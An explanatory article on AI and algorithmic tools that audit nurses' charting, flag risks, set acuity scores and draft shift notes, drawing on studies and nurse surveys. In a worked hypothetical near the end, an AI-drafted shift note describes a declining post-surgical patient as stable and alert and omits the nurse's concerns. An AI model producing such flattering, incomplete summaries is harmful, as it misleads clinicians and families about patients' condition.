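# AI Tools That Review Nurses' Charting and Question Clinical Judgement

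## What nurses chart and how software reads it

Hospitals and nursing homes use software that reads what nurses record about their patients. It may warn that a patient could be getting worse, flag a missing entry, draft text for the record, or calculate a figure for planning staffing. Most of these tools run inside the electronic health record (EHR). Some use machine learning, while others do arithmetic that nurses used to do on paper. In both cases, nurses supply much of the data, and the output may differ from their own assessment of the patient.

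### A 12-hour shift

A seven-to-seven day shift on a medical ward opens with handoff, when the night nurse goes through each patient with the day nurse, often using a summary sheet. The sheet, whose older name is Kardex, lists diagnoses, allergies, resuscitation status, diet and wound-care instructions, and nurses update it during the day. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Documentation Components*, a chapter of an open nursing textbook, points out that a Kardex in pencil is not a legal document, so anything relevant on it must also go into the permanent record.

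The nurse then examines each patient and fills in the flowsheet, a timed grid with hours across the top and observations down the side. The grid includes heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, temperature, level of consciousness, pain, skin condition, drains, position in bed, and fluids in and out. Some monitors send their readings to the grid automatically, and the nurse types or clicks the rest. Nurses also attach free-text comments to the numbers. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined these comments for vital signs in *Contribution of Free-Text Comments to the Burden of Documentation*.

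Jacques, Will and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Nurses’ Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record*, cite averages of 631 to 875 flowsheet entries per 12-hour shift, about one a minute. At their own health system, NYU Langone in New York, the EHR vendor's activity logs put flowsheet work at 31.11% "per 12-hour shift", which could mean a share of the whole shift or only of the time in the EHR. Nurses in the same project guessed that documentation took from 10% to 50% of their shift. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, warns against quoting one fixed share for all nurses, since logs, direct observation and self-report measure different things.

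Drugs have their own page, the medication administration record, which lists each medicine with its dose, route and schedule. The nurse signs it with the date and time of every dose. The care plan sets out nursing diagnoses (problems that nurses can treat, such as a risk of falling) and the care that should follow from them. Progress notes describe in free text what the nurse found and did, and how the patient responded. Some hospitals also ask for a workload form at the end of the shift, with the time each patient took. The nurse then gives the second handoff, to the night nurse.

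### What is missing and what is late

A flowsheet has a row for level of consciousness but none for a patient who answers a little more slowly than yesterday. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, says that prediction models work mostly from the medical record, which leaves out how patients answer questions and how they walk. An intensive care nurse in the same article describes patients who look unwell while their laboratory results and monitor readings look fine. A nurse can put such an impression into a progress note, but many tools never read the notes.

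Measured values can be wrong too. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, are less accurate on darker skin. *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, a 2026 opinion piece by Nogueira and Gleason, cites research in which nurses were 48% more likely to document a call to a doctor or other provider in the four hours before a low oxygen level that the oximeter had missed. If that finding holds, the nurses had noticed something while the flowsheet still showed normal oxygen levels.

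Entries also lag behind care, mostly because nurses treat sick patients first and type afterwards. Dean, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores*, measured the delay at a children's hospital, but only for children who later needed an emergency team or an unplanned move to intensive care. When nurses calculated the warning score in their heads, it appeared in the EHR a median of 54 minutes after the vital signs. The median fell to 20 minutes once the EHR calculated the score. Charting was slowest for the children with the lowest scores, which suggests that nurses charted the worrying patients first.

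An EHR typically stores both the time of an event and the time somebody filed the entry. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* (2019) describes the problem that late filing creates for a tool that checks drug orders against doses given. The tool misses errors while it waits for late entries, but if it doesn't wait, it reports errors that are only late charting.

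Some entries are wrong as well as late. For *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nurses at one Chinese hospital. The nurses described marking a blood transfusion as finished while it was still running, copying care plans forward before seeing the patients, and entering the same body position for a whole row of rooms. One said nurses sometimes scored patients as more prone to bedsores than they were, because the hospital could charge a fee for high-risk patients. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these practices are. Fluid records have a more innocent version of the problem. In *Understanding Nursing Staff Perspectives on Fluid Balance Charting*, a Nordic focus group study, nursing staff said they often estimated what patients drank, and that some caught up on the charting at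 the end of the shift. NursingCenter's *Pocket Card Nursing Documentation* (2025) tells nurses to label late entries as late and never to chart ahead of time.

### From entries to output

The simplest tools are fixed-point scores. *SEND*, a 2015 paper on a vital-signs system for a UK hospital, explains how the usual early warning score works. A lookup table gives each vital sign points according to how abnormal it is, and the software adds them up, with a higher total meaning a sicker patient.

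The Braden scale, which estimates the risk of a pressure injury (a bedsore), runs in the other direction, with lower scores meaning higher risk. *Pressure Injury Risk Assessment in Nursing Practice* (2026) lists the six things a nurse rates: sensory perception, moisture, activity, mobility, nutrition, and friction and shear. Each is rated from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), except friction and shear, which stops at 3, so totals run from 6 to 23. A patient who cannot leave her bed might get 3, 3, 1, 2, 3 and 2, for a total of 14, which is a moderate risk. A total above 18 counts as low or no risk. Because a Braden warning is based on the sum of the nurse's own clinical judgements, the nurse can check the total and see which rating lowered it most.

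A trained prediction model is harder to check. To build one that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, a developer gathers the records of many past patients, marks which of them had sepsis, and runs a program that adjusts the weight on each input until the combined score separates the two groups as well as it can. The hospital then runs the model on its current patients' entries repeatedly through the day and chooses a threshold above which a score produces an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The model may have hundreds of weights, so a nurse usually cannot redo the calculation at the bedside.

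Developers train and test models on finished records, but the models then run on records that nurses are still filling in. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) compared one model's performance under the two conditions and found only a small overall drop on live records. It traced the inconsistencies to differences between the live data feed and the research database, and to entries that changed over time. Engineers can rebuild a data feed, but getting nurses to chart sooner is as much a staffing problem as a technical one.

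Language models produce text rather than a score. The software gives the model chart entries, or a transcript of speech, with an instruction such as "summarize this shift", and the model generates a passage word by word, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. A wrong sentence in that passage can read as well as a right one. Writing in American Nurse in 2025, Kenrick Cato and Victoria Tiase similarly distinguish older AI, which analyses data and returns a prediction, from generative AI, which uses the data to make something new, such as a note. They add that many of the decision aids nurses use are still plain rules.

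### Four ways to contradict a nurse

A risk alert is a message that a patient may have, or may soon develop, a condition such as sepsis. The bedside nurse normally sees it, and often others do too. In the wards that *Clinical impact of implementing a rapid-response team* (2021) describes, the alert appears on a screen in front of the nursing station. The nurse must then check the patient and decide whether to call for help. Nogueira and Gleason describe a case that they say came from a working nurse. The software marks a patient as high-risk after surgery because of small changes in her vital signs. Her nurse knows that her heart rate always runs a little high, and can see that her colour and breathing are better than the day before.

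A documentation flag means that a chart entry is missing, late or inconsistent, or suggests an event that nobody reported. *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* (2019) describes handheld devices on which a clock icon turns amber when a patient's vital signs are due and red when they are overdue by 30% of the interval between observations. The patient's last score sets that interval. Under the protocol in *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* (2019), for instance, a score of 2 means observations at least every six hours. The red icon looks the same whether the nurse still has to take the readings or only has to enter them. A summary for all patients also appears on the ward's computers, where colleagues can see it.

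A language model can draft a note about the shift from chart data or speech, which the nurse reviews before it enters the record. The draft may contradict what the nurse saw. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees described how a patient's oxygen can drop and the nurse can deal with it and chart it later, while the vital signs the monitor stored for that time look normal. A draft based on those readings would describe an uneventful afternoon, and the nurse would have to notice the error and correct it before signing. BCCNM, the nursing regulator in British Columbia, holds nurses accountable for verifying every entry that AI helped to generate.

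An acuity score rates how much nursing care a patient needs. It is often calculated from charting, and managers use it to decide how many nurses a ward gets. The bedside nurse may never see it. If a patient who took up most of her morning gets a low score, she has no message to answer. She has to find out that the score exists, then raise it with a manager or the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Late charting can lower the score further, because care that nobody has entered yet isn't counted, and the busiest nurses are likely to be the furthest behind.

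### Terms for accuracy and trust

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a tool flags. *Characteristics of Nursing Home Resident Movement Patterns* (2022) gives the Braden scale a sensitivity of 74% at admission, using a cut-off score of 18 or below. Out of 100 new patients who will develop a pressure injury, the nurse's first Braden score flags about 74.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. For the Norton scale, an older bedsore score, *Pressure Injuries and Management after Spinal Cord Injury* (2022) reports 32.5%, so about one in three patients flagged for extra precautions will get a sore. Positive predictive value falls as the condition gets rarer, even if sensitivity stays the same, so a tool can catch most cases of sepsis and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert.

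Alert fatigue means responding to alerts more slowly or by reflex after many have proved unhelpful. In the editorial *Deciding with the machine*, Limongi (2026) imagines a night nurse who gets her third sepsis alert for patients she has examined and found stable. By now, she dismisses the message without thinking.

Automation bias is over-reliance on a tool, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, the nurse follows wrong advice, such as moving a grey, sweating patient down the queue because the software rated him low-risk. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the tool raised no alert. Limongi describes a new nurse who puts off reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system had flagged nothing. His scenes are illustrations, and experiments are needed to measure how often nurses make such errors.

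An override is a nurse's decision not to follow a tool's output, whether or not the software records it. A nurse who examines a flagged patient, finds him well and moves on has overridden the alert. Limongi wants hospitals to let nurses record these disagreements with a single click, and to use them to adjust the model. He argues that if nurses have to justify every disagreement in writing, agreeing becomes the easier choice.

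### Advice and mandatory protocols

The consequences of overriding a tool's output depend on whether the hospital treats it as advice, which the nurse can weigh before carrying on, or ties it to a mandatory protocol, which fixes the response in advance. At the children's hospital that Dean and colleagues studied, a nurse must notify a physician and re-evaluate the child within two hours if the score is 3. At 4, doctors and the charge nurse must come to the bedside promptly. At 5 or more, the nurse must call the rapid response team, a small group from intensive care. The EHR adds up the points and shows a prompt, but the obligation comes from hospital policy, and another hospital could treat the same 5 as a suggestion. Nurses made the mandatory call in 87% of cases before the automatic calculator was introduced and in 94% during its first months.

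Dean and colleagues describe the score as an aid and "not an absolute decision point", which is slightly at odds with a rule that a 5 always means a call. Still, the rule is easier to defend because it requires only a call. A needless call takes up the team's time, but it also brings more trained people to look at the child. A protocol that requires treatment is riskier, because a false alert can then harm the patient directly. Scientific American reports that at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, a sepsis flag led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for a woman whose kidneys were failing, and the bedside nurse could stop them only by refusing a direct instruction.

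## Documentation flags and managers' dashboards

Unlike a protocol for the patient's care, such as the one for intravenous fluids, a documentation flag concerns the record. A manager may see the flag before the nurse who wrote the entry does. The same entries also go into timeliness reports and acuity scores, so nurses' notes about their patients become data about the nurses' own work.

### Chart Advisor

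PointClickCare, which sells an EHR for nursing homes and other senior care, launched Chart Advisor for skilled nursing facilities in October 2025 (PointClickCare, 2025). These are US nursing homes that have licensed nurses on duty around the clock. In May 2026 it announced another version for senior living communities, where residents usually need less nursing (PointClickCare, 2026).

Chart Advisor scans residents' records continuously. According to a blog post, *Leveraging Unstructured Data to Improve Care and Reimbursement at PointClickCare* (2025), this includes free-form text, so the tool can look for events that staff described in their notes but never reported. For example, a night nurse might write that she found a resident sitting on the floor beside his bed and helped him up. Many homes would treat that as a fall, so the tool should flag the note if nobody opened an incident report.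 It should ignore a note recording a daughter's comment that her father fell at home last spring. A simple search for the word "fell" would miss the first note and flag the second.

According to a Senior Housing News article sponsored by PointClickCare, the flags in senior living cover falls, pressure injuries, elopement (a resident leaving the building or a safe area without staff knowing) and the use of psychotropic drugs, which act on mood or behaviour. Drug use should be easier to find than elopement, because the medication record lists each drug by name, while the only trace of an elopement might be a remark that a visitor brought a resident back from the car park.

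Julia Rizhevsky, PointClickCare's vice president for product management and AI strategy, says in the same article that users must be able to trace a flag to its source data, typically a recorded interaction between staff and a resident. Users can then quickly dismiss a wrong flag by comparing it with the original sentence. They can also see which staff member wrote the entry, since chart entries normally carry their author's name.

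Rizhevsky says that the software may suggest a next step but the caregiver decides what to do. In PointClickCare's sales sheet *Chart Advisor for Skilled Nursing* (2025), clinical leaders, such as a director of nursing, make the first decision. They see all the suggested events on one dashboard and validate each one. The tool then tracks the tasks required after a confirmed event, such as notifications after a fall. The floor nurse presumably learns of the flag when a leader asks her for a missing note. If she disagrees, perhaps because the resident sat on the floor on purpose, she has to persuade the leader. The company describes no separate way for her to object.

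PointClickCare claims that the tool saves 30 minutes per fall, and that the average number of follow-up notes per incident rose from 1–2 to 6–10. The sheet includes no number of facilities, time period or comparison group for either figure. Writing the extra notes could also take up most or all of the time saved, since four to nine more notes at five minutes each (a guess) would take 20 to 45 minutes. Floor nurses probably do most of that work, while the 30 minutes saved may be their manager's. Still, a resident who has hit his head needs repeated checks, and one note would be too few. The sponsored article also includes a customer's claim that staff at Pinnacle Living in Virginia spent 50% less time per shift reviewing and reconciling documentation for possible risk events.

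A buyer would also need to know how often the tool is wrong. PointClickCare's launch announcements and sales sheet include neither a sensitivity nor a positive predictive value. False flags are hard to avoid because unreported events are rare among ordinary notes. If staff at a home write 300 notes a day and three describe an unreported event, a tool that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce about three correct flags and six false ones a day. The manager might be happy with that, because nine flags are much less reading than 300 notes, but the nurses who have to answer for the six false ones might not be.

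### The case for checking every chart

Nursing homes do miss events, or at least fail to report them. PointClickCare's *The Hidden Cost of Skilled Nursing Documentation Compliance Gaps*, citing a Medicare Advocacy article, states that homes fail to report 43% of falls with major injury. The company has an obvious interest in that number, but *Insights & News in Healthcare Safety*, from the patient safety organisation ECRI, also warns that underreported falls skew safety data, mislead families and endanger residents. A home can fail to report a fall that its own nurses described in their notes. Software that reads the notes could help most in those cases, because the information already exists and nobody has acted on it.

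*Technological Evolution and Research Trends of Intelligent Question-Answering Systems in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, reports that most hospitals use software to check whether records are timely and complete. Staff still check the content by hand, reading a sample that covers only a limited part of the records. Periodic audits are also slow, and PointClickCare points out that a quarterly one may find gaps that are months old. By then a manager can correct the paperwork, but it is too late to call a doctor about a fall. If a flag arrives the next morning, the home can still examine the resident and change his care plan.

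People miss errors even when looking for them. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in simulated discharge summaries for cancer patients. Oncology specialists found 47.8% of the errors on average. The language models GPT o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 87.8% and 97.8%, respectively. Summaries with planted errors are tidier than a real nursing record, so the gap between people and software may be smaller in practice.

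PointClickCare promotes the product on financial grounds as much as clinical ones. In the launch announcement, chief executive Dave Wessinger says that it "protects organizations from costly financial exposure due to incomplete documentation". Inspectors can fine a home for missing records, and a missing note weakens its defence in court. These risks give homes good reason to find undocumented falls, but also a reason to chase notes that make no difference to the resident. PointClickCare acknowledges that nurses in short-staffed homes put care before charting, so the care may have happened even where the note is missing.

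### Language models as auditors

Few published studies test language models as auditors of nursing records. *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 studies that had appeared by June 2025. Only two covered systems for managing nursing documentation, which generated records or suggested nursing diagnoses. Ma and colleagues also note that evaluations on real patient-care data remain limited.

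The closest work to an audit of nursing text comes from Germany. In *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care*, Pilz, Gebert and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that recommends nursing interventions when a resident enters a nursing home. They first examined 11 sets of records from two homes and found that staff had documented most of the relevant facts only occasionally. A language model then searched the free text for facts about mobility that the structured fields lacked. Its agreement rate with nursing professionals, the reference standard, was 76%. The researchers had nurses validate everything the model extracted before the rest of the system used it, which seems wise at that rate. The tool was designed to plan care at admission, and nobody used it to check staff during a shift.

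A model can also report conditions that patients don't have. In *Large Language Models in Action*, a small proof of concept in an infectious disease unit, a model reported pressure ulcers in two of seven patients who had none on record. The researchers could not identify the cause but suspected ambiguous or poorly structured text in the clinical or nursing records. The model then chose dressings appropriate to the ulcers it had wrongly reported. In a nursing home, a flag like that could start a search for missing wound notes when there was no wound to document.

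Researchers have studied discharge summaries more, though doctors usually write those. *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a checklist of 46 questions about each of 50 summaries and compared their answers with clinicians' labels. The best models reached a Cohen's kappa of around 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If model and clinician each answer yes to a yes-or-no question half the time, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree in 75% of cases. Across 46 such questions, they would differ on 11 or 12 per summary. All the models had trouble recognising entries that clinicians had labelled unclear.

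Another project got much better results with a narrower task. For *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, clinicians graded 1,876 summaries, and the researchers used the grades to train models to recognise "perfect" content in particular fields. On summaries held back from training, the models scored 87% to 95% on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The team then ran them on 107,000 summaries. The models did worse on medication changes, and the researchers suggest that the more than twenty clinicians who did the grading may have judged those entries differently. Such disagreement would limit how well a model trained on their grades could do.

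Documentation flags are mainly for missing entries, which may be the hardest problem to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models that check AI-drafted notes against the transcript of the consultation. With one exception, the models could verify what a note contained but did little better than chance at noticing what it left out. The paper hypothesizes that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check. If so, a nursing home should get better results by giving the model a fixed list of questions (did someone tell the doctor, did someone update the care plan?) than by asking it to find gaps. Chart Advisor's task tracking seems closer to the fixed list, but it works only after the tool has found the fall.

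Apart from the German prototype, these studies used doctors' documents, AI drafts or only a few patients. None of them measured what happens when a nurse receives an audit result during a shift, so it is unknown whether receiving one would improve care or just interrupt it.

### What reaches the manager

Hospital managers can examine charting without a product like Chart Advisor. Epic's EHR, which many US hospitals use, includes audit tools for nurse managers, and UW–Madison ICEP's *Inpatient Nurse Manager Quick Wins* (2026) is the agenda for a one-hour class on them. Managers spend 25 minutes learning to audit a chart with tools that include AI summaries, an event log and flowsheet reports. Another 18 minutes cover managing the unit, including a list named Workflow Surveillance Metrics for monitoring "unit documentation compliance" and an Assignment Wizard for balancing patient assignments.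 The class ends with dashboards and reports on unit performance. Hospitals will differ in how much of this software they use.

The way a dashboard groups such data affects what a manager learns from it. Falls grouped by place and hour can point to a staffing problem. Kristin Stewart, director of nursing at Saint Therese of Woodbury in Minnesota, says in the sponsored Senior Housing News article that seeing when and where falls happened led her to ask about staffing levels, care times and dining room cover. The article also credits the tool with helping her praise her team and show them where they could improve. If a dashboard grouped the same falls by who filed the note, a nurse could appear to have a poor record just because she worked the understaffed evenings.

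Timeliness measures raise the same difficulty. The software calculates the share of observations that were on time by comparing when each was due with when the nurse made or filed it. Somebody has to choose whether to use the time it was made or the time it was filed, and how long a delay to allow, so the measure is less objective than it seems.

### A late entry

A hypothetical nurse on a medical ward has four patients, whose vital signs are due at 08:00, 12:00 and 16:00. Of the twelve sets due in her shift, she enters the first eight on time. At 15:45 she measures the first patient's vital signs and writes them on paper. In the next bed, the second patient is breathing fast and has become confused. She calls the rapid response team, stays with him and helps move him to intensive care at 17:10. The team enters his readings as it works. She reaches her other two patients at 17:20 and 17:30,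 finds them both stable, and enters the three outstanding sets at 17:40.

Suppose the ward's dashboard counts a set as on time if the nurse files it within an hour of the due time. Three of her twelve sets are late, so her score is 75%. If the dashboard used the time of measurement instead, the 15:45 set would count as on time and her score would be 83%. Neither score accounts for the emergency. The call to the response team and the transfer are recorded in the second patient's chart, while the late entries are in the other three patients' charts, and a program that only compares times does not connect them.

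Part of the delay was real, because two patients waited 80 and 90 minutes too long for their observations. A manager ought to know that, but a low score beside the nurse's name doesn't help the manager answer the useful question of who could have covered for her. She could explain each late entry in a comment, but that would mean more charting at the end of a bad afternoon.

*Implementing recommended falls prevention practices for older patients in hospitals in England* combined ward observations with conversations with nurses. Nurses completed their falls documentation when they found time to use the EHR, and often entered prevention plans during the night shift. Someone who saw only the filing times might conclude that the day staff had ignored the risk of falls. The forms also helped at least one nurse, who said the assessment tool reminded her of things she might not think of straight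 away, such as whether a patient had non-slip socks on.

### Acuity scores and the 2024 union survey

Because acuity scores miss care that nobody has charted yet, the nurse's hour at that one bedside may hardly count towards the ward's staffing.

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, asked its members about these scores in a survey that ran from January 18 to March 4, 2024. More than 2,300 responded. Half said their employer used algorithms to determine acuity from EHR data and predict how many hours of nursing care a patient would need. Of that half, 69% (about 35% of all respondents) said the computer's measurement did not match their own assessment.

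The figure doesn't separate scores that were too low from scores that were too high. Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of the union, said the scores understated patients' needs every day, on unit after unit. She said the low scores leave wards with too few nurses, who then can't chart in real time, and the late charting lowers the next scores. That mechanism is plausible, but the survey recorded only nurses' opinions. A hospital could test it by recalculating a day's scores once all the late entries are in.

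Around 12% of nurses in the survey said that a computer generated their handoff reports with the help of AI. Among nurses whose employers used such reports, 48% (roughly 6% of all respondents) said the reports did not match their own assessment. In facilities where software scored a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. For software that assesses pain or wounds from images and sound, the figure was 29%.

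Later summaries omit some of these denominators. National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024) attributes the disagreement over acuity to about two-thirds "of nurses", which readers could easily mistake for two-thirds of the whole sample. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, writes that significant portions of nurses disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and handoffs. In the union's own release, nurses disagreed with acuity scores and handoffs, and the figure for risk scores measured whether nurses could change them.

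The survey's respondents were union members who chose to answer, and the union was campaigning on AI at the time. The headline was that AI "degrades and undermines patient safety", but an opinion survey cannot establish effects on outcomes. It is better evidence that by early 2024 many nurses worked with scores they disagreed with, and that a sizeable share of those with predictive scores could not change them.

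### Whether nurses change how they chart

By 2026 pollsters were also asking nurses whether the monitoring itself affected their work. Black Book Research polled 202 nurses that August, and TechTarget reported the results in *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. In the poll, 65% felt watched or tracked by at least one AI system, 52% said they had changed the timing of their documentation or the sequence of care to avoid negative flags, and only 38% felt safe overriding AI.

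Other answers suggest why. About 71% said individual activities could be traced to a nurse, and 51% said data from AI went into performance reviews or coaching. Laws and contracts determine whether a hospital may also use the data for discipline. Over half (56%) said managers treated AI output as objective even when context was missing, and 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, as the nurse with the three late entries would. A third said they were less willing to report a near miss, an error that could have harmed a patient but didn't. That would be a serious side effect for a system meant to uncover unreported events.

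The 52% covers quite different behaviour. Entering vital signs at the bedside instead of an hour later changes the timing of documentation, and most people would welcome it, but leaving a frightened patient to clear an overdue box changes the sequence of care and makes the patient worse off. TechTarget also gives the figure as the share who changed the sequence of care to meet clinical targets, a different claim that makes the result harder to interpret.

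The sample of 202 nurses is small. Even if Black Book had drawn them at random from all US hospital nurses, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so the 52% could be anything from 45% to 59%, though the 65% would still be a majority. TechTarget does not explain how the firm recruited the nurses, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Becker's Hospital Review's *79% of nurses lose time to unproductive charting* reports a much larger survey by KLAS Research, in which 79% of 80,147 respondents said they lost time to unproductive charting. That question was about workload, so it cannot confirm the figures on surveillance.

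Black Book Research, a market research firm, describes itself in *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* as a source of "crowdsourced performance evaluations" and says that it runs annual satisfaction surveys on healthcare technology. It also claims to be free of vendor influence and financial ties. However, it benefits from findings that attract attention, and its *Nurses Week Report* (2026) makes clear that it offers its reports to software companies as well as hospitals. The August results could still be correct, but they come from a press campaign rather than a peer-reviewed study.

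In an earlier and larger Black Book Research poll, *Clinicians Have Become Healthcare's Human Middleware* (2026), 72% of 1,154 nursing respondents also reported a mismatch between the order in which the EHR asks for documentation and how nursing work unfolds. If they are right, nurses who chart in the order that suits their patients will sometimes be recorded as late or out of sequence.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, gives more detailed accounts. It opens with a fictional nurse whose day combines real nurses' experiences. She checks AI charting summaries for errors, and she has spent a week failing to find anyone who can override the scheduling software. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) says the research consisted of eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop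 with about 60. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, so the report is not independent of the union's survey. HCA Healthcare, the hospital company that uses the scheduling software, replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to judge the software. Wells and Park accept that they cannot tell how common the experiences are.

Hospitals could test the 52% figure without another survey by comparing the EHR's event times and filing times for the months before and after a dashboard went live. If nurses had started charting sooner, the gap between the two times would shrink across the whole shift. A cluster of entries in the last few minutes before each deadline, with more identical values among them, would suggest that some nurses were charting just to meet the deadline.

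## Shift notes and summaries drafted by AI

Nurses who lose time to charting might welcome software that writes part of the record. Epic, whose EHR includes the audit tools for managers, also sells an AI assistant named Art, which can draft a nurse's end-of-shift note. The nurse must approve the text before it enters the record. How much that protects the patient depends on what the model left out and how carefully the nurse reads the draft.

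### How Art drafts a shift note

An end-of-shift care plan note records a patient's progress towards the goals for the shift. As Epic describes it, the nurse first chooses those goals, such as keeping the patient's pain at 4 out of 10 or below, and then charts as usual. For the note, Art gathers entries from the flowsheet, the medication administration record, the orders and earlier notes, and drafts a summary structured around the goals. The nurse reviews, edits and signs the draft.

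Starting from the nurse's goals is sensible because it gives her some control over the note before the model writes anything. However, a problem that first appears later in the shift has no goal attached to it. The model has to pick it out from hundreds of other entries, and Epic does not explain how Art selects what to include in the note.

Doctors, patients and families all read these notes. Epic quotes a doctor at Mercy, a large US health system, who uses them before morning rounds to find out what happened overnight. WakeMed, in North Carolina, shares them with patients and their families. Epic also relays a comment from a relative in another state, who sleeps better when she can read that her grandmother had a good day. That reassurance is a benefit, but an overly cheerful draft could mislead a reader like her, who cannot see the patient and has little other information.

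### Speech, start-of-shift summaries and rival products

Chart with Art, a different tool, turns a nurse's spoken findings into chart entries. TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI* describes a pilot on a medical-surgical ward in Miami Beach, Florida. The nurse explains the tool to the patient, switches it on and describes each finding aloud into a handheld device during a head-to-toe examination. Doctors already talk through much of a consultation, but nurses do a lot of their work in silence, so the pilot group wrote scripts and practised narrating. Patients who heard that their breath sounds were clear began to ask what that meant, and the chief nursing officer considers those conversations a benefit. The hospital did not yet have figures on nurses' documentation time.

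Chart with Art might mishear a number or put a finding in the wrong row, but the nurse can catch the error while still at the bedside. An end-of-shift draft starts from entries already in the chart, including any wrong ones, and the nurse sees it hours after the events.

A third feature, Inpatient Insights, summarises recent events for a nurse or doctor taking over a patient's care. *Healthcare Intelligence* (McGunigal, 2025), a set of slides on Epic's AI, lists it separately from the end-of-shift and speech features. At Riverside Health in Virginia, nurses can use it to review the last 36 hours. Epic says that those who do so spend 10% to 20% less time reviewing notes and results than colleagues who don't. Nurses who choose to use it may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the tool may not account for the whole gap.

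HCA Healthcare developed Nurse Handoff with Google Cloud to draft the report that a nurse gives the colleague taking over. Oracle, which sells a rival EHR, and Ambience Healthcare, which specialises in turning speech into documentation, also offer nursing tools. Tools that work from speech are more like Chart with Art, and they can record an observation that has no flowsheet row, as long as the nurse says it aloud.

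A handoff report matters more when it replaces a conversation, because the incoming nurse can't ask the outgoing nurse about anything it leaves out. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* describes automated handoffs at University of Michigan Health-Sparrow in Lansing, where Epic's software assembles sections of the chart and highlights certain data for the incoming nurse. According to the union, the two nurses do not talk. The article lists details a colleague might otherwise pass on, such as a dose moved back two hours because of a pharmacy mistake, or a happy memory that makes a patient's dressing change easier to bear.

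### How a draft can contradict the nurse

A note drafted by AI can differ from the nurse's judgement because it emphasises some events, leaves out others and may draw a conclusion she never reached. No alert box or red icon marks the difference, so she has to notice it herself before she can object.

Engineers decide which parts of the chart an AI summary tool can use. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early Epic summary tool at UC San Diego Health that used a 2023 version of GPT-4. The tool drew on hospital discharge summaries, emergency doctors' notes and clinic doctors' notes. Nursing notes were not among its sources, so a nurse's worry could reach the summary only if a doctor had repeated it. Epic designed that version for clinics and emergency departments, and Art's shift note does use nursing entries.

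Consider a hypothetical 78-year-old man two days after bowel surgery. At 07:15 his nurse sets two goals, which are to keep his pain at 4 or below and to have him walk the corridor twice. His flowsheet for the day includes these entries:

| Time | Heart rate | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Pain | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 80 | 14 | 97% | 3 | Alert and oriented |
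| 12:00 | 88 | 18 | 95% | 3 | Walked the corridor with help |
| 16:00 | 96 | 20 | 94% | 2 | Declined second walk. Comment: "Slower to answer than this morning. Daughter says he isn't himself." |

At 18:30 the nurse phones the surgeon on call, who agrees to see the patient that evening. She has not charted the call when she opens the draft a quarter of an hour later. It reads:

> Patient progressing toward goals. Pain well controlled at 2–3/10. Walked in corridor with assistance. Alert and oriented. Vital signs stable. Continue current plan of care.

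Most of this has some basis in the chart, which makes it easy to accept. He was alert and oriented at eight in the morning. None of his readings would look alarming alone, but his heart rate and breathing rate rose all day while his oxygen fell, and the nurse never called them stable. The draft also omits her comment and the walk he refused. It could not have included the phone call, because nothing in the chart recorded it. After correction the note might read:

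> Pain goal met (2–3/10). Walking goal not met: walked once at 12:00, declined at 16:00. Since 08:00 heart rate up from 80 to 96, breathing rate up from 14 to 20, oxygen down from 97% to 94%. At 16:00 slower to answer than in the morning; daughter says he isn't himself. Surgeon on call informed at 18:30, will review this evening. Recheck alertness at 20:00.

New confusion after surgery can be an early sign of infection, among other things. A night nurse who read the corrected note would probably see this man first, but she would have no reason to if she read the original draft. "Alert and oriented" is the easiest error for the day nurse to catch, because she has just been worrying about his confusion. The missing comment is harder to catch, because at the end of a long day she has to remember what she typed at four o'clock about this particular patient.

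### Time savings, and what 32 seconds allows

All the published figures on time saved by Art's shift notes come from Epic. Epic reports that the average time per note at Mercy fell 85%, from 3.5 minutes to about 32 seconds. Nurses at UNC Health in North Carolina began using the feature on two wards in August 2024 and have since produced more than one million notes with it. Epic says that they completed the AI-drafted notes over 55% faster than manual ones and saved more than 28,000 hours.

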